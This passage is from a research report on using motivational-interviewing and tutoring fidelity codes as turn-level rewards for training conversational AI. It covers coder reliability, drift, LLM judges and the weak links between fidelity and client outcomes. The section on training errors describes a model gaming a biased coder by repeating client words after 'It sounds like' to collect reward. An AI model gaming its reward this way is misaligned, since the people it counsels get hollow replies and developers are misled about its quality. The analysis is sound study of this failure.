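Version 4 of the MITI replaced those two ratings, and its first reliability results were better. In a 2016 study of the new version, Moyers and colleagues had four undergraduates code 50 recordings. Agreement was good to excellent except on Emphasizing Autonomy and the percentage of complex reflections. That percentage depends on how coders distinguish simple from complex reflections, and a turn-level reward would require them to make that distinction many times in every conversation.

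Other teams have had less success with the global ratings. Chinman, Ebener and colleagues (2018), in *Testing implementation support for evidence-based programs in community settings*, used an earlier version of the MITI in a trial of a substance-use prevention program for young teenagers at 29 Boys and Girls Club sites. They compared each of eight observers with the program's trainer, who had coded 16 videotaped sessions as a reference. On measures calculated from behavior counts, the observers' agreement with the trainer ranged from 0.88 to 0.93 on Krippendorff's alpha. Agreement on the five global ratings was so low that the researchers dropped all five and judged the quality of delivery by the counts alone. These were group sessions with teenagers, which may be harder to rate as a whole than a conversation with one client.

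### When totals match but turns don't

All the ICCs so far compare session totals, which can match even when coders disagree about individual utterances. Suppose two coders read the same 40 counselor utterances and each marks 10 as complex reflections. Their totals match, even if they marked only 5 of the same utterances.

| | B: complex reflection | B: something else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: complex reflection | 5 | 5 | 10 |
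| A: something else | 5 | 25 | 30 |
| Total | 10 | 30 | 40 |

The coders agree on 30 of the 40 utterances, so observed agreement (Pₒ) is 0.75. Each coder marks a quarter of the utterances. By chance, they would both mark 0.25 × 0.25 of them and both leave 0.75 × 0.75 unmarked, so expected agreement (Pₑ) is 0.625. Kappa is therefore (0.75 − 0.625) / (1 − 0.625), or 0.33, which is poor.

A supervisor could use either coder's labels to find out how often a counselor uses complex reflections, because the coders' mistakes cancel out in the total. Neither set of labels is reliable enough for a developer who gives a model one point for each complex reflection, turn by turn, because half of the utterances that earn a point from coder A earn nothing from coder B.

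Lord and colleagues found this pattern in real sessions. They modified a transcription program so that three coders could label every utterance, then compared their labels on 31 sessions that all three had coded. For client statements of commitment to change, such as "I am going to stop drinking", the ICC for session totals was 0.44 and the kappa for single utterances was 0.01. The coders found roughly the same amount of commitment in a session but almost never in the same places. The size of the gap is hard to interpret because ICC and kappa are different statistics. A few codes showed no gap, but it was widest for theoretically important codes such as the types of change talk. At a 2014 conference, researchers who had double-coded 14 sessions with the MITI also reported lower estimates from kappa than from the ICC, according to Mangold International's *Assessing motivational interviewing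 2.0* (2014).

The coders in the 2015 study reached a kappa of 0.71 across all codes combined, which counts as good. That figure mostly reflects the common codes, so a developer who relied on it would miss the kappa of 0.01 for commitment.

Some of the disagreement was about where one utterance ends and the next begins. When the researchers counted only utterances whose boundaries both coders agreed on, kappa rose to 0.77, so most of the disagreement was about the codes. A chatbot's turns have fixed boundaries, which would remove part of this problem.

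### Training coders and keeping them consistent

Coders don't need to be therapists, but they need a lot of practice. The two students in the 2003 study trained for 40 hours over four weeks. They first coded alongside an expert, then worked alone while the expert coded some of the same recordings. They settled their differences in weekly meetings. *Primary care nurses' performance in motivational interviewing* cites the manual for MITI 3.1.1, which recommends more than 40 hours of training and probably weekly group coding afterwards. The Stockholm group trains its coders for 120 hours, holds weekly group codings and has every coder score the same 12 recordings twice a year.

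Counselors' ratings of themselves can't replace these coders' scores. Beckman and colleagues asked 134 employees of Swedish institutions for young people and for adults with substance use problems to rate their own MI skills after recorded sessions. Their ratings were only weakly related to the coders' scores. Six sessions of monthly supervision with detailed MITI feedback didn't make their self-ratings more accurate than ordinary group supervision did.

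The regular checks are meant to catch drift, a gradual change in how a coder applies the codes. Lord and colleagues had their coders rescore 26 sessions two to six months after first scoring them. The coders' agreement with their own earlier scores had a kappa of 0.79, only a little above the 0.71 between different coders. The researchers suggest this may be because the coders gave up their personal definitions and moved toward the group's, or because the MISC has too many codes for anyone to apply consistently.

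If coders became stricter about complex reflections halfway through a long training project, the model would receive less reward for the same turn, and the developer might conclude that the model had got worse. Mixing some old turns into each new batch would reveal this drift, provided the coders couldn't tell which turns were old.

### Automated coders

Each coder in the 2015 study coded about 300 minutes of recorded sessions a week. A model in training can produce far more conversation than that, so a developer would probably need software to do most of the coding.

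Attempts to automate MI coding are older than today's language models. Members of Lord's team worked on detecting counselor reflections from linguistic features in 2012, and in 2014 they published work on judging MI fidelity with statistical text classification. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Augmented LLMs Achieve Therapist-Level Responses in Motivational Interviewing*, mention a later system, ReadMI, which analyzes MI conversations in real time. They built their own models to predict the quality users perceive in a conversation, and identified 17 behaviors, some consistent with MI and some not, that help explain the predictions. They used these findings to improve a prompt for GPT-4, which slightly reduced its inappropriate advice. Their models are useful for finding faults, but a reward based on perceived quality would have the same weaknesses as user ratings.

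A developer can use a language model as the judge by giving it the manual's definitions and the conversation so far, then asking which codes the latest turn deserves. Overall accuracy is a poor measure of such a judge. In the sessions that Lord and colleagues studied, a judge that called every client utterance neutral would be right 82% of the time, but it would have a kappa of 0 and would never find any change talk.

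A more informative test is to have two trained coders and the judge label the same turns, then, for each code, compare the judge's kappa with each coder to the coders' kappa with each other. Human coders agree closely on questions, and the judge has the advantage of seeing question marks, which Lord and colleagues removed from their transcripts to avoid influencing the coders. For commitment, a judge could match the human kappa of 0.01 by guessing. A claim that a judge model agrees with people as well as people agree with each other therefore means little without the human kappa for that code.

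Errors by the human coders also limit a judge's measured agreement with them. If a coder miscodes one turn in ten, even a judge that always gave the correct code would agree with that coder on only 90% of turns. Reference codes that several experts have discussed and agreed on would make a fairer test, much as Chinman and colleagues measured their observers against the trainer. A random sample of sessions may contain only two or three examples of a rare code such as confrontation, so the developer would have to collect or write more to learn whether the judge can recognize it.

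### What errors do in training

Suppose a turn earns one point when the coder gives it a certain code, and the coder is wrong on a random quarter of turns, both among those that deserve the code and among those that don't. A turn that deserves the code earns 0.75 points on average, and a turn that doesn't earns 0.25. Training still moves the policy the right way because the better turn earns more, but the difference between good and bad turns is half what it would be if the coder made no errors.

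This slows learning. Suppose one way of replying to a hesitant client deserves the code 60% of the time and another deserves it 50% of the time. The careless coder gives it to them 55% and 50% of the time. Because the gap is half as wide, it takes about four times as many coded turns to tell with the same confidence which reply is better.

Consistent errors have a different effect. The score for a turn x can be written as

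r(x) = t(x) + b(x) + e

where t(x) is the score that the turn deserves, b(x) is the error that the coder always makes on turns of that kind, and e is random error that averages zero. Over enough turns e averages out, but b(x) doesn't, so the policy learns to maximize t(x) + b(x). If a coder takes every sentence that starts with "It sounds like" for a complex reflection, the model can repeat the client's words after that phrase and collect the point each time. More coded turns would only teach it the habit more thoroughly.

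A developer can't determine from kappa which kind of error is present. The two coders who agreed on only 5 complex reflections might both have been tired, or one might count a reflection as complex only when it names a feeling. Having coders score the same turns twice helps to separate these cases, because a tired coder will disagree with their own earlier codes, while a coder following their own rule will repeat them. The coders in the 2015 study disagreed with themselves nearly as often as with one another, which suggests that much of their disagreement came from inconsistency, the kind of error that is less harmful for training.

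Averaging several coders reduces random error. If a single coder has a reliability of ρ, the average of k similar coders has a reliability of

kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

so three coders with a reliability of 0.50 each would together reach 0.75. Averaging also dilutes one coder's private rule, but it does nothing about a mistake they all make.

A judge model doesn't get tired as a human coder does, and it usually treats similar turns alike, so it tends to repeat its errors in the same direction across thousands of turns. A human coder and a judge model are therefore not equally good sources of reward, even if they have the same kappa against an expert. Averaging three answers from the same judge reduces only the part of its error that varies between answers.

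Some developers would use codes to select training examples, keeping only the conversations that pass a threshold. Dunn and colleagues simulated this for 10,000 counselors, using the MITI's reflection-to-question ratio and a threshold of 1. With a reliability of 0.90, 4% of the counselors passed when they should have failed and 2% failed when they should have passed. With a reliability of 0.50, the figures were 11% and 3%. Wrongful passes were more common because the average counselor in the simulation was well above the threshold, and the researchers expect more wrongful failures in a weaker group. Scores close to the threshold are the least trustworthy, so a developer could discard those conversations.

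Published reliability figures may also overstate how reliable coding will be in training, because they come from counselors who differ widely from one another. If the variance between sessions is 36 and the coders' error variance is 12, the ICC is 36/48, or 0.75. Many training methods compare several replies from the same model to the same client, and these replies may be much more alike. If their variance is only 4 and the error variance is still 12, the ICC falls to 4/16, or 0.25. Moyers and colleagues raised a related concern in 2003, suggesting that teams studying very similar counselors may need special training materials for rare behaviors. A developer should therefore test coders and any judge models on the replies they will have to compare, and test them again as training changes those replies.

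No reliability statistic can detect an error that all the coders share. If the same trainer taught all the coders to code flattery as affirmation, their kappa for Affirm could be 1. To find that kind of mistake, researchers have to check whether the clients of high-scoring counselors are more likely to change.

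## Whether fidelity scores predict client outcomes

Counselors who follow motivational interviewing closely tend to hear more change talk from their clients, but fidelity scores only weakly predict what those clients do afterwards. Some of the pooled correlations with later behavior are indistinguishable from zero. The coded moves could affect clients' behavior more or less than these correlations suggest, and researchers have run few of the experiments that would show which.

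### The proposed causal chain

*Toward a Theory of Motivational Interviewing* (Miller and Rose, 2009) proposes two hypotheses about how motivational interviewing (MI) works. The technical hypothesis is that when a counselor uses MI-consistent methods, the client voices more change talk and less sustain talk, and the change talk builds into commitment and then change. The relational hypothesis is that empathy and the spirit of MI also help clients change in their own right, by making it safe to explore a problem.

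Both hypotheses could be true, but if the relational hypothesis explained most of MI's benefit, a reward built from behavior codes would leave out most of what helps, because empathy is rated as a global score and not as a behavior code.

### From the counselor's behavior to the client's talk

The best evidence for the first link comes from experiments in which researchers controlled how the counselor behaved. In a 1993 trial by Miller, Benefield and Tonigan, the same counselors gave problem drinkers feedback about their drinking in one of two styles, chosen at random. They either argued for change and confronted resistance (an older term that included sustain talk) or listened reflectively and drew out the client's own concerns. Miller and Rose report that clients voiced about twice as much change talk and half as much resistance in the reflective style. They also describe an earlier study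 in which clients' resistance rose and fell as clinicians switched between directing and reflecting within a session.

Other researchers have examined ordinary sessions one remark at a time. In *Client language as a mediator of motivational interviewing efficacy* (2007), Moyers, Martin and colleagues coded 38 sessions from five sites of Project MATCH, a large trial of treatments for alcohol problems. They calculated transition probabilities, which show how often one kind of remark follows another. For example, if change talk made up 20% of a client's remarks overall but 30% of those right after a reflection, reflections would seem to encourage it. Change talk tended to follow MI-consistent remarks. Sustain talk tended to follow MI-inconsistent remarks and was less likely than expected after MI-consistent ones. Moyers and Martin had tested the same link in *Therapist influence on client language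 during motivational interviewing sessions* (2006).

This evidence is the closest to a turn-level reward because it concerns what happens right after a single counselor move. The client's answer can't have caused the counselor's remark, which came first, but something earlier could have caused both. Miller and Rose point out that change talk made counselors more likely to respond in an MI-consistent way, so a willing client could set off a run of good codes that the counselor did little to start.

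Two meta-analyses have pooled the correlations across studies. *The Technical Hypothesis of Motivational Interviewing* (Magill, Gaume and colleagues, 2014) covered 12 studies with 1,004 clients. *A Meta-Analysis of Motivational Interviewing Process* (Magill, Apodaca and colleagues, 2018) covered 36 studies with 3,025 clients, with raw data obtained for 34 of them, which reduces the risk that researchers had published only their favorable results. In these studies, MI-consistent behavior includes open questions and reflections, so it is broader than the MITI's three MI-adherent codes. MI-inconsistent behavior includes confrontations, warnings and unsolicited advice.

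| Link | 2014 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| MI-consistent behavior and more change talk | 0.26 | 0.55 |
| MI-consistent behavior and more sustain talk | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.40 |
| MI-inconsistent behavior and less change talk | 0.17 | not significant |
| MI-inconsistent behavior and more sustain talk | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| MI-consistent share of counselor behavior and change talk's share of client talk | – | 0.11 |
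| Change talk and better outcome | 0.06 (not significant) | 0.01 (not significant) |
| Sustain talk and worse outcome | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Balance of change talk over sustain talk and better outcome | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Empathy and better outcome | – | 0.04 (not significant) |

The correlation of 0.55 in the first row partly reflects session length. Sessions in the 2018 analysis ran from 15 minutes to two hours, and longer sessions have room for more reflections, change talk and sustain talk. Magill and colleagues accept that length inflates the correlation, though they don't think it explains all of it. They also suggest that good MI brings out both sides of a client's ambivalence, which would explain why MI-consistent behavior is correlated with more sustain talk as well as more change talk.

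Using shares instead of counts removes most of the effect of length. The MI-consistent share of the counselor's behavior has a correlation of 0.11 with the share of the client's change language that favors change, so it accounts for only about 1% of the variation in that language. The two MITI ratios have even weaker correlations with the balance of client talk, at 0.05 for the percentage of complex reflections and 0.03 (not significant) for the reflection-to-question ratio.

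### From the client's talk to behavior change

Sustain talk predicts client outcomes more clearly than change talk does. In the 1993 trial, clients who resisted more during the session drank more 6, 12 and 24 months later, but the amount of change talk did not predict later drinking. Both meta-analyses found the same pattern. Change talk helps predict the outcome only when researchers weigh it against sustain talk, and Magill and colleagues conclude that the balance of the two matters more than either count alone.

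Some individual studies support a role for change talk. In the second study in *Client language as a mediator of motivational interviewing efficacy*, change talk predicted drinking even after accounting for how severe the client's problem was at the start. The clients came from all three treatments at one Project MATCH site. Only one of the treatments was based on MI, so a client's talk may show how ready they are to change, whatever treatment they receive.

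Few researchers have tested the whole chain from counselor behavior through client language to outcomes. Moyers, Martin and colleagues did in *From in-session behaviors to drinking outcomes* (2009), and reported that change talk partly explained the effect of counselor behavior on drinking. But when Magill and colleagues pooled the raw data from that study, the simple correlation between change talk and later drinking among its 118 clients was 0.04, so more change talk went with slightly more drinking. The 2009 result therefore probably depends on which other variables the statistical model included. *Understanding the process of motivational interviewing* (2016), a systematic review of 37 studies, concludes that client language was consistently related to good outcomes. But Magill and colleagues counted the same review's results separately for each of seven proposed paths, and found clear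 support for two and mixed support for the other five.

If motivational interviewing (MI) worked only by shifting the balance of client talk, the correlation between the counselor's share of MI-consistent behavior and the client's later behavior would be roughly the product of the correlations for the two links, 0.11 × 0.16, or about 0.02. Magill and colleagues call the effects small and conclude that MI sessions must involve more than the theory has so far specified.

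#### Commitment and timing

Counting change talk may be too crude. The psycholinguist Paul Amrhein worked with Miller's team on recordings of 84 clients in drug treatment, from a trial in which adding MI had made no overall difference. He separated statements of desire, ability, reasons, need and commitment, and rated the strength of each instead of counting them. Only the strength of commitment directly predicted later abstinence, and how it changed over the session mattered more than where it started. Clients who did well became steadily more committed, including some who had begun by defending their drug use.

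Miller and Rose report that later studies of people with gambling and cocaine problems also linked commitment to outcomes. But a study in a Swiss emergency department found that statements of ability predicted drinking and statements of commitment didn't. Commitment is also one of the codes on which Lord and colleagues' coders almost never agreed about the same utterance, so it would be an unreliable reward for single turns even if it is the best predictor over a session.

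Among clients who did badly, or who claimed an abstinence that their urine tests contradicted, commitment dropped about a third of the way through the session and again at the very end. Miller's treatment manual required counselors to present feedback from the client's assessment at the first point and ask for a change plan at the second, and they did both whether or not the client was ready. In Miller and Rose's view, a skillful MI counselor would have noticed the client pulling back and waited. A scheme that gave points for completing the manual's steps would have rewarded counselors for going ahead when they were losing the client.

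Miller and Rose also doubt that commitment language itself causes change. They think it more plausible that MI triggers a private shift, such as a decision, and that commitment language is a sign of that shift. They compare this to a couple deciding to marry before there is a ring or an announcement. If they are right, getting a client to use commitment language without the underlying shift would achieve nothing.

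### Empathy and outcome

The relational hypothesis began with a much stronger result. In the trial that led Miller to describe MI, the correlation between supervisors' rankings of counselors' empathy and clients' outcomes was 0.82 at six months, 0.71 at 12 months and 0.51 at 24 months. With only nine counselors, even the six-month correlation has a wide 95% confidence interval, from about 0.34 to 0.96.

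The 2018 meta-analysis found almost no relationship between counselors' empathy or MI spirit and clients' later risky behavior across 21 groups of clients. Both had a correlation of 0.04 with less risky behavior, and neither correlation differed significantly from zero. Results varied between groups, as is normal with small samples. Empathy correlated with less drinking in a group of 91 college students (0.28), but with worse medication adherence in a group of 33 patients (also 0.28).

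Part of the difference from Miller's early trial may come from what the researchers compared. His supervisors ranked counselors, and averaging the results of several clients per counselor cancels out much of the luck in each client's life. Most later studies relate one session's score to one client's outcome, so none of that luck averages out. The later counselors were also more alike. They worked in clinical trials that trained and monitored them, and their empathy scores averaged 4.3 out of 5. Only two or three of the samples in the 2018 analysis had average rather than good relational scores, so it provides little evidence about what happens when a counselor is cold or inattentive.

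*From Persuasion to Partnership* treats both the technical and the relational mechanism as supported by evidence from human healthcare. That overstates the pooled evidence for the relational mechanism, at least among trained counselors in trials.

### Studies that use MITI scores

Most of the studies in the 2018 analysis used the longer MISC. For seven groups in its empathy analysis, with 626 clients in total, researchers rated the counselors with other instruments, including early versions of the MITI. In these groups, the correlations between counselor empathy and clients' later risk behavior ranged from −0.17 to 0.28, where a negative correlation means that more empathy went with less risk behavior. None was statistically significant, and their average, weighted by the number of clients, is close to zero.

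Version 4 of the MITI has had fewer tests. When it was new, Jelsma, Mertens and colleagues (2015) wrote in *How to Measure Motivational Interviewing Fidelity in Randomized Controlled Trials* that researchers still needed to show that its scores predicted outcomes for at least some problems before using it more widely. DeVargas (2018) tested it in *Motivational Interviewing and the Family Check-Up*, using sessions in which counselors gave 134 young adults feedback on an assessment. Clients whose counselors scored higher on several measures of MI adherence reported fewer health risk behaviors afterwards, such as substance use and risky sex. Higher scores were also associated with more change talk, and clients who voiced more change talk used less marijuana later.

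The result is encouraging because it concerns the current version, but only four counselors took part, and they differed significantly in fidelity. Anything else that made one counselor more effective, such as experience or the kind of client they saw, could look like an effect of MITI scores. DeVargas also tested several scores against several behaviors, which makes it more likely that some would appear related by chance. Unexpectedly, clients who explored their own feelings and values more openly went on to use more marijuana and have more sexual partners.

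### Adherence and competence in other therapies

Studies of other kinds of psychotherapy have found no stronger relationship between fidelity and outcomes. Webb, DeRubeis and Barber published the best-known meta-analysis in 2010, covering 36 studies. The average correlation with outcome was 0.02 for adherence (using the prescribed procedures) and 0.07 for competence (using them well). Neither differed significantly from zero.

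Results varied a good deal between the studies behind these averages. Competence was more closely related to outcome in studies of depression and in studies that didn't control for the alliance, the working relationship between therapist and client. Researchers disagree about whether to control for it. If a strong alliance is a separate cause of improvement, leaving it out exaggerates the effect of competence. But if competent therapists help people by building a strong alliance, controlling for it removes part of the effect researchers want to measure. Collyer, Eisler and Woolgar later reviewed studies of therapy for children and adolescents and found a correlation with outcome of about 0.10 for adherence and almost none for competence.

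The adherence result is the most relevant to a reward based on behavior counts. A coder who counts reflections and affirmations is mainly measuring adherence, or whether the counselor did what was prescribed, and across many therapies adherence has, on average, had almost no relationship with client outcomes.

### How a useful code can show a weak correlation

A weak correlation doesn't prove that a code is useless. Errors in measurement reduce correlations even when the underlying relationship is real. If the errors in the fidelity score are unrelated to those in the outcome, the expected correlation is

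observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of fidelity score × reliability of outcome)

With a true correlation of 0.20, a fidelity score with a reliability of 0.6 and an outcome measure with a reliability of 0.8, this gives

0.20 × √(0.6 × 0.8) ≈ 0.14

Psychologists call this attenuation. We can run the same formula backwards to estimate the correlations Webb and colleagues would have found with perfect measurement. With these reliabilities, the correlation would rise from 0.07 to 0.10 for competence and from 0.02 to 0.03 for adherence, so attenuation alone can't explain why the results are so close to zero.

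A developer can't simply use the corrected figure either. Correcting for errors in the outcome measure is fair, because the developer cares about the client's actual drinking, not the questionnaire. But errors in the fidelity score will also be in the reward, so the correction shouldn't remove them. In the example, the correlation between the coded score and the client's true outcome would be 0.20 × √0.6, or about 0.15.

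Correlations also shrink when the counselors in a study behave alike. Researchers select, train and monitor the counselors in trials, so few do badly. If fidelity varies half as much among trial counselors as among counselors in general, and a one-unit increase in fidelity helps clients equally in both groups, a true correlation of 0.20 falls to about 0.10. With the same measurement errors as before, researchers would expect to observe about 0.07, the figure that Webb and colleagues found for competence. The match is a coincidence of the chosen numbers, but the example shows that a modest real effect can produce a correlation near zero. Magill and colleagues name restricted range as a limitation of their study and recommend testing the relational hypothesis in community programs, where counselors vary more.

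The typical study is also too small to detect effects of this size. The samples in the 2018 meta-analysis averaged 75 clients. With that many clients, an observed correlation of 0.14 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.09 to 0.36, so the same study could easily have appeared to show that fidelity has no effect. Pooling samples gives a narrower interval. When Magill and colleagues left out the samples with the least reliable coding, the confidence interval for the pooled correlation between empathy and risk behavior ran from −0.10 to 0.03. A large benefit from empathy is therefore unlikely among these counselors, but a modest one is still possible.

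#### Responsiveness

A useful move may also show little correlation with outcomes because good counselors don't use it equally with everyone. Therapists adjust what they do to how the client is doing, which the psychologist William Stiles and his colleagues call responsiveness. A surgeon who takes the hardest cases may lose more patients than a colleague without being a worse surgeon. Similarly, when counselors give the most help to the clients in most trouble, that help can look ineffective in the data.

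Suppose each statement emphasizing the client's autonomy reduces later drinking by one drink a week. Without any such statements, clients who arrive ready to change would cut down by 10 drinks a week, and reluctant clients by 4. A responsive counselor makes 2 of these statements to each ready client and 8 to each reluctant one.

| Client | Reduction without the statements | Statements made | Total reduction |
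|---|---|---|---|
| Ready | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| Reluctant | 4 | 8 | 12 |

Every client cuts down by 12 drinks, so the number of statements has no relationship with the outcome, even though each statement helped. If the counselor had made 9 statements to reluctant clients instead of 8, those clients would have cut down by 13 drinks, and the correlation would be positive. With 7 statements, it would be negative. The correlation depends both on whether the statements help and on how closely the counselor matches the number of statements to the client's need.

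The argument supports coding autonomy statements but not giving every one the same reward. A model that earned a point for each would learn to make them to everyone, including ready clients who might prefer to get on with a plan. Amrhein's results suggest why that could do harm, because the same request for a change plan suited clients who were ready for it but came too early for those who weren't. To teach a model to be responsive, a coder would have to judge whether each move suited the client at that point in the conversation, which is harder than judging whether the move occurred.

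Anyone can also invoke responsiveness to excuse a null result for a favorite technique. Researchers can check this explanation by measuring how much difficulty clients were having before the move and comparing those with similar difficulty. They can also compare counselors whose clients were randomly assigned, so that no counselor has a harder group on average. If the technique still shows no benefit in these comparisons, and the counselors vary enough in how much they use it, responsiveness is a less convincing explanation.

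### How a correlation can exaggerate a code's value

Clients can also affect fidelity scores. A willing client makes it easy to do MI well, because there is change talk to reflect, effort to affirm and little to argue about. Jelsma and colleagues cite a study in which nurses used more MI skills with patients who were already preparing to change. Those patients would probably have had better outcomes than others with any nurse.

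In the example of the ready and reluctant clients, the ready ones might cut down by 10 drinks and the reluctant ones by 4, whatever the counselor says. If the counselor finds ready clients easier to work with and scores 4.5 with them but 3.5 with the others, higher fidelity goes with better outcomes in every case, even though it didn't cause them. Coders can strengthen the false impression that fidelity helped if they mark a counselor down for having a stubborn client.

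Easy clients and responsive counselors therefore shift the correlation in opposite directions, and researchers seldom know which effect is larger. So 0.14 is not necessarily a minimum that better measurement would only raise. Adjusting for clients' initial motivation helps with both problems, but a questionnaire only partly captures whether a client has privately decided to change.

#### Experiments on fidelity

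The best way to test whether fidelity affects clients is to change it deliberately and see whether they change too. The 1993 trial experimentally controlled counselors' behavior, and the confrontational style produced much more resistance. Clients who resisted more went on to drink more, but the two styles did not differ overall in their effect on drinking. The trial had only 42 participants, some of them on a waiting list, so it could have missed a moderate difference. Still, showing that a style increases resistance and that resistance predicts drinking doesn't show that the style increases drinking. The clients who resisted most may have been those who would have kept drinking anyway.

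Miller and Rose describe a larger experiment with 140 clinicians. A two-day workshop followed by feedback on recordings, coaching or both improved their MI skills more than the workshop alone, and clients of clinicians who had the extra training voiced more change talk and commitment. This is evidence that training affects what clients say. Miller and Rose acknowledge that no single study had yet connected training to counselor behavior, client talk and later outcomes.

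Trials that compare whole treatments also provide evidence, though it is less precise. Miller and Rose cite one in which problem drinkers who received motivational enhancement therapy, a form of MI with feedback on assessment results, reduced heavy drinking more than those who received nondirective counseling, in which the counselor listens without steering toward change. This suggests that the directional part of MI adds something to good listening. In another trial, counselors who used MI techniques in an apparently authoritarian style had no effect. Neither trial isolates the effect of a single code, because a treatment differs from its comparison in many ways. The success of a whole treatment therefore doesn't show that adding one complex reflection would help.

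The effect of a move may also depend on the counselor and the client. Gaume, Magill and colleagues (2013), in *Under what conditions?*, coded 174 sessions with young Swiss men who drank heavily and had not sought treatment. They tested whether change talk linked counselor behavior to drinking three months later, and report that the answer varied with characteristics of both counselor and client. Similarly, Miller and Rose report that angry clients who resisted being told what to do did particularly badly with counselors who departed from MI. A penalty for confrontation may therefore matter most with such clients.

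### What a higher score could buy

If the link between fidelity and outcome were causal and linear, a correlation of 0.20 would mean that raising fidelity by one standard deviation improves the outcome by 0.20 standard deviations. In a group of drinkers whose weekly consumption after counseling has a standard deviation of 10 drinks, this would reduce each client's drinking by 2 drinks a week on average, enough to move a typical client from the 50th to about the 58th percentile of improvement.

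| Assumed causal correlation | Drinks saved per client per week |
|---|---|
| 0.20 | 2 |
| 0.10 | 1 |
| 0.02 | 0.2 |

The bottom row uses the product of the two links in the 2018 meta-analysis and amounts to about one drink every five weeks. The effect in the top row would be worth having, especially from a model that could talk to many thousands of people at little cost. A developer can't tell from the present evidence which row is closest to the truth, or rule out a causal effect of zero.

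A linear relationship between fidelity scores and outcomes is a strong assumption. The counselors in the 2018 analysis had an average empathy score of 4.3 with a standard deviation of 0.8, so they had little room to improve: one standard deviation above the average would be 5.1 on a scale that stops at 5. A model that began with scores like those of Reger and colleagues' health care professionals would have more room, but the trials provide little evidence about counselors at that level, so the benefit of improving from poor to fair practice is mostly a guess. It might be larger than the trial correlations suggest, because counselors who do harm are rare in these trials and the harm they do can't show up in the results.

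Training could also push a model's use of complex reflections above the human range. A typical counselor might make one in 8 of 40 turns, and a very good counselor in 15. A model rewarded for each one could make one in all 40. A line fitted to counselors between 8 and 15 gives no information about 40, where the benefit could level off or turn into harm as the client tires of hearing every remark interpreted. Counselors who make many complex reflections also usually have to listen closely to do it, and the listening may be what helps. If a model raised its count in some other way, the correlation researchers measured in human counselors might not apply to it.

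## How tutoring moves are coded and whether they predict learning

Researchers have coded tutoring for decades, as they have counseling, but have never settled on one scheme. Most of their evidence about learning is correlational. One large randomized trial measured both tutors' moves and students' learning. Students learned more when their tutors had expert-like suggestions, but the tutors' coded moves changed so little that those changes probably don't account for most of the gain.

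### Many schemes and no standard

A fidelity measure assesses how closely a practitioner follows a defined treatment. Motivational interviewing has founders, a network of trainers and a description of good practice that MITI coders can apply. Tutoring covers many methods. One tutor may drill times tables while another never answers a question directly, and a coder can record what each does but has no common standard for judging their fidelity.

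Researchers have therefore written schemes to suit their own purposes. *Tutorial dialogue modes in a large corpus of online tutoring transcripts* (Morrison and Nye) describes one with 125 kinds of dialogue act. *Tutor Move Taxonomy* (2026) presents a much broader draft from the National Tutoring Observatory, which sorts moves mainly by whether they help the tutor decide how to proceed, teach the student, or support the student's motivation and confidence. Researchers may also use the same term differently. The Observatory's draft defines "probing" as asking a yes-or-no question or one with a fixed set of answers, while *Tutor CoPilot* (Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) counts "probing questions" among the good practices it wants tutors to adopt.

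Maurya, Srivatsa and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying AI Tutor Evaluation*, found that research on AI tutors also lacks an agreed protocol for having people judge how well the tutors teach. They compared four earlier schemes, no two of which covered the same qualities, and combined them into one.

None of these schemes is as well established as the MITI. Classroom talk moves probably come closest, because they belong to Accountable Talk, a defined approach in which teachers get students to explain their ideas and respond to each other's.

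### How much talk gets one label

Coders of talk moves work in the smallest units, single sentences. *Using Transformers to Provide Teachers with Personalized Feedback on their Classroom Discourse* (2021) describes 501 transcripts of math lessons in which experts labeled each teacher sentence with one of six moves or "none". The six moves are keeping everyone together (making sure students are listening), getting students to relate to a classmate's idea, pressing for accuracy (asking for a mathematical contribution), pressing for reasoning (asking for an explanation), restating (repeating a student word for word), and revoicing (putting a student's idea into different, often more academic, words). Restating and revoicing closely resemble the MITI's simple and complex reflections. Like those reflections, they depend on the previous remark, so the researchers' software takes each teacher sentence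 together with the student sentence before it as input.

Experts have also coded talk moves in one-to-one and small-group teaching. *Towards Actionable Pedagogical Feedback* (2025) uses 121 coded sessions from Saga Education, a nonprofit that provides high school math tutoring, alongside 567 classroom sessions. In the Saga sessions, tutors produced about three utterances for every student utterance. Some codes don't apply when a student is alone with a tutor, because there is no classmate's idea to relate to.

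Maurya and colleagues' rubric fits a turn-level reward most directly because annotators use it to rate a whole tutor reply. The researchers took 192 conversations from two collections of math tutoring and cut each one off where the student had made a mistake or become confused. They collected 1,596 next replies from seven language models and from human tutors. Annotators judged every reply on eight dimensions, such as whether it located the mistake and whether it gave away the answer. For most dimensions, they chose between "yes", "to some extent" and "no". *AITutor-EvalKit* (2025) describes a later, larger version of the collection, with 491 dialogues labeled on four of the dimensions.

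In *When Help is Unhelpful*, Zhang, Ross and colleagues introduced TutorMoments, a benchmark released as a preview in 2026 that uses a longer stretch of talk as its unit. They recruited 27 math teachers, all with more than three years' experience, to read transcripts of remote tutoring with American students in grades 2 to 7. The teachers marked 1,536 moments at which a tutor scaffolded the work (made it more accessible) or pushed for rigor (made it more demanding), or should have done so. For each moment, teachers described the situation, the tutor's action and the result in their own words. A language model then split the descriptions of tutors' actions into short statements and sorted them into 13 categories, which the researchers had refined by hand.

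| Direction | Moves |
|---|---|
| Scaffolding | Guiding questions toward an answer; breaking the problem into steps; explaining, modeling or co-solving; alternative representations and analogies; hints and reminders; supplying answers, steps or corrections |
| Rigor | Prompting for explanation or justification; withdrawing support so that the student works alone; increasing complexity; prompting the student to check or reconsider an answer |
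| Neutral | Affirmations and check-ins; moving to a new problem or topic |
| Neither | Other, mostly logistics |

To test a model, the researchers stop a real transcript at one of these moments and have the model continue the conversation with a simulated student for three turns. They chose three turns because a strategy such as breaking a problem into steps often doesn't show in a single turn.

The largest coding unit comes from research on expert human tutors. In *Dialogue Modes in Expert Tutoring* (2008), Whitney Cade, Natalie Person and colleagues argued that coding one speech act at a time loses the context that gives it meaning. They proposed coding "modes", sustained phases of a session with a distinct teaching purpose. Cade (2009) identified eight modes in a thesis on the same topic. Lecture and scaffolding took up most of the dialogue in both math and science, although tutors used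 them differently in each. Cade warns against generalizing across subjects.

A mode lasts too long to be the reward for a single turn, but it could help a coder judge that turn. During a lecture, a tutor may ask "So what do we get for x?" only to check that the student is following, while during scaffolding the same question gives the student the next step to work out. A coder could note the session's current mode and then judge whether the next turn suits it.

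### One exchange under two schemes

Suppose a student is adding 3/4 and 1/8 and says, "I added the tops and the bottoms, so it's 4/12." A tutor could reply in either of these ways:

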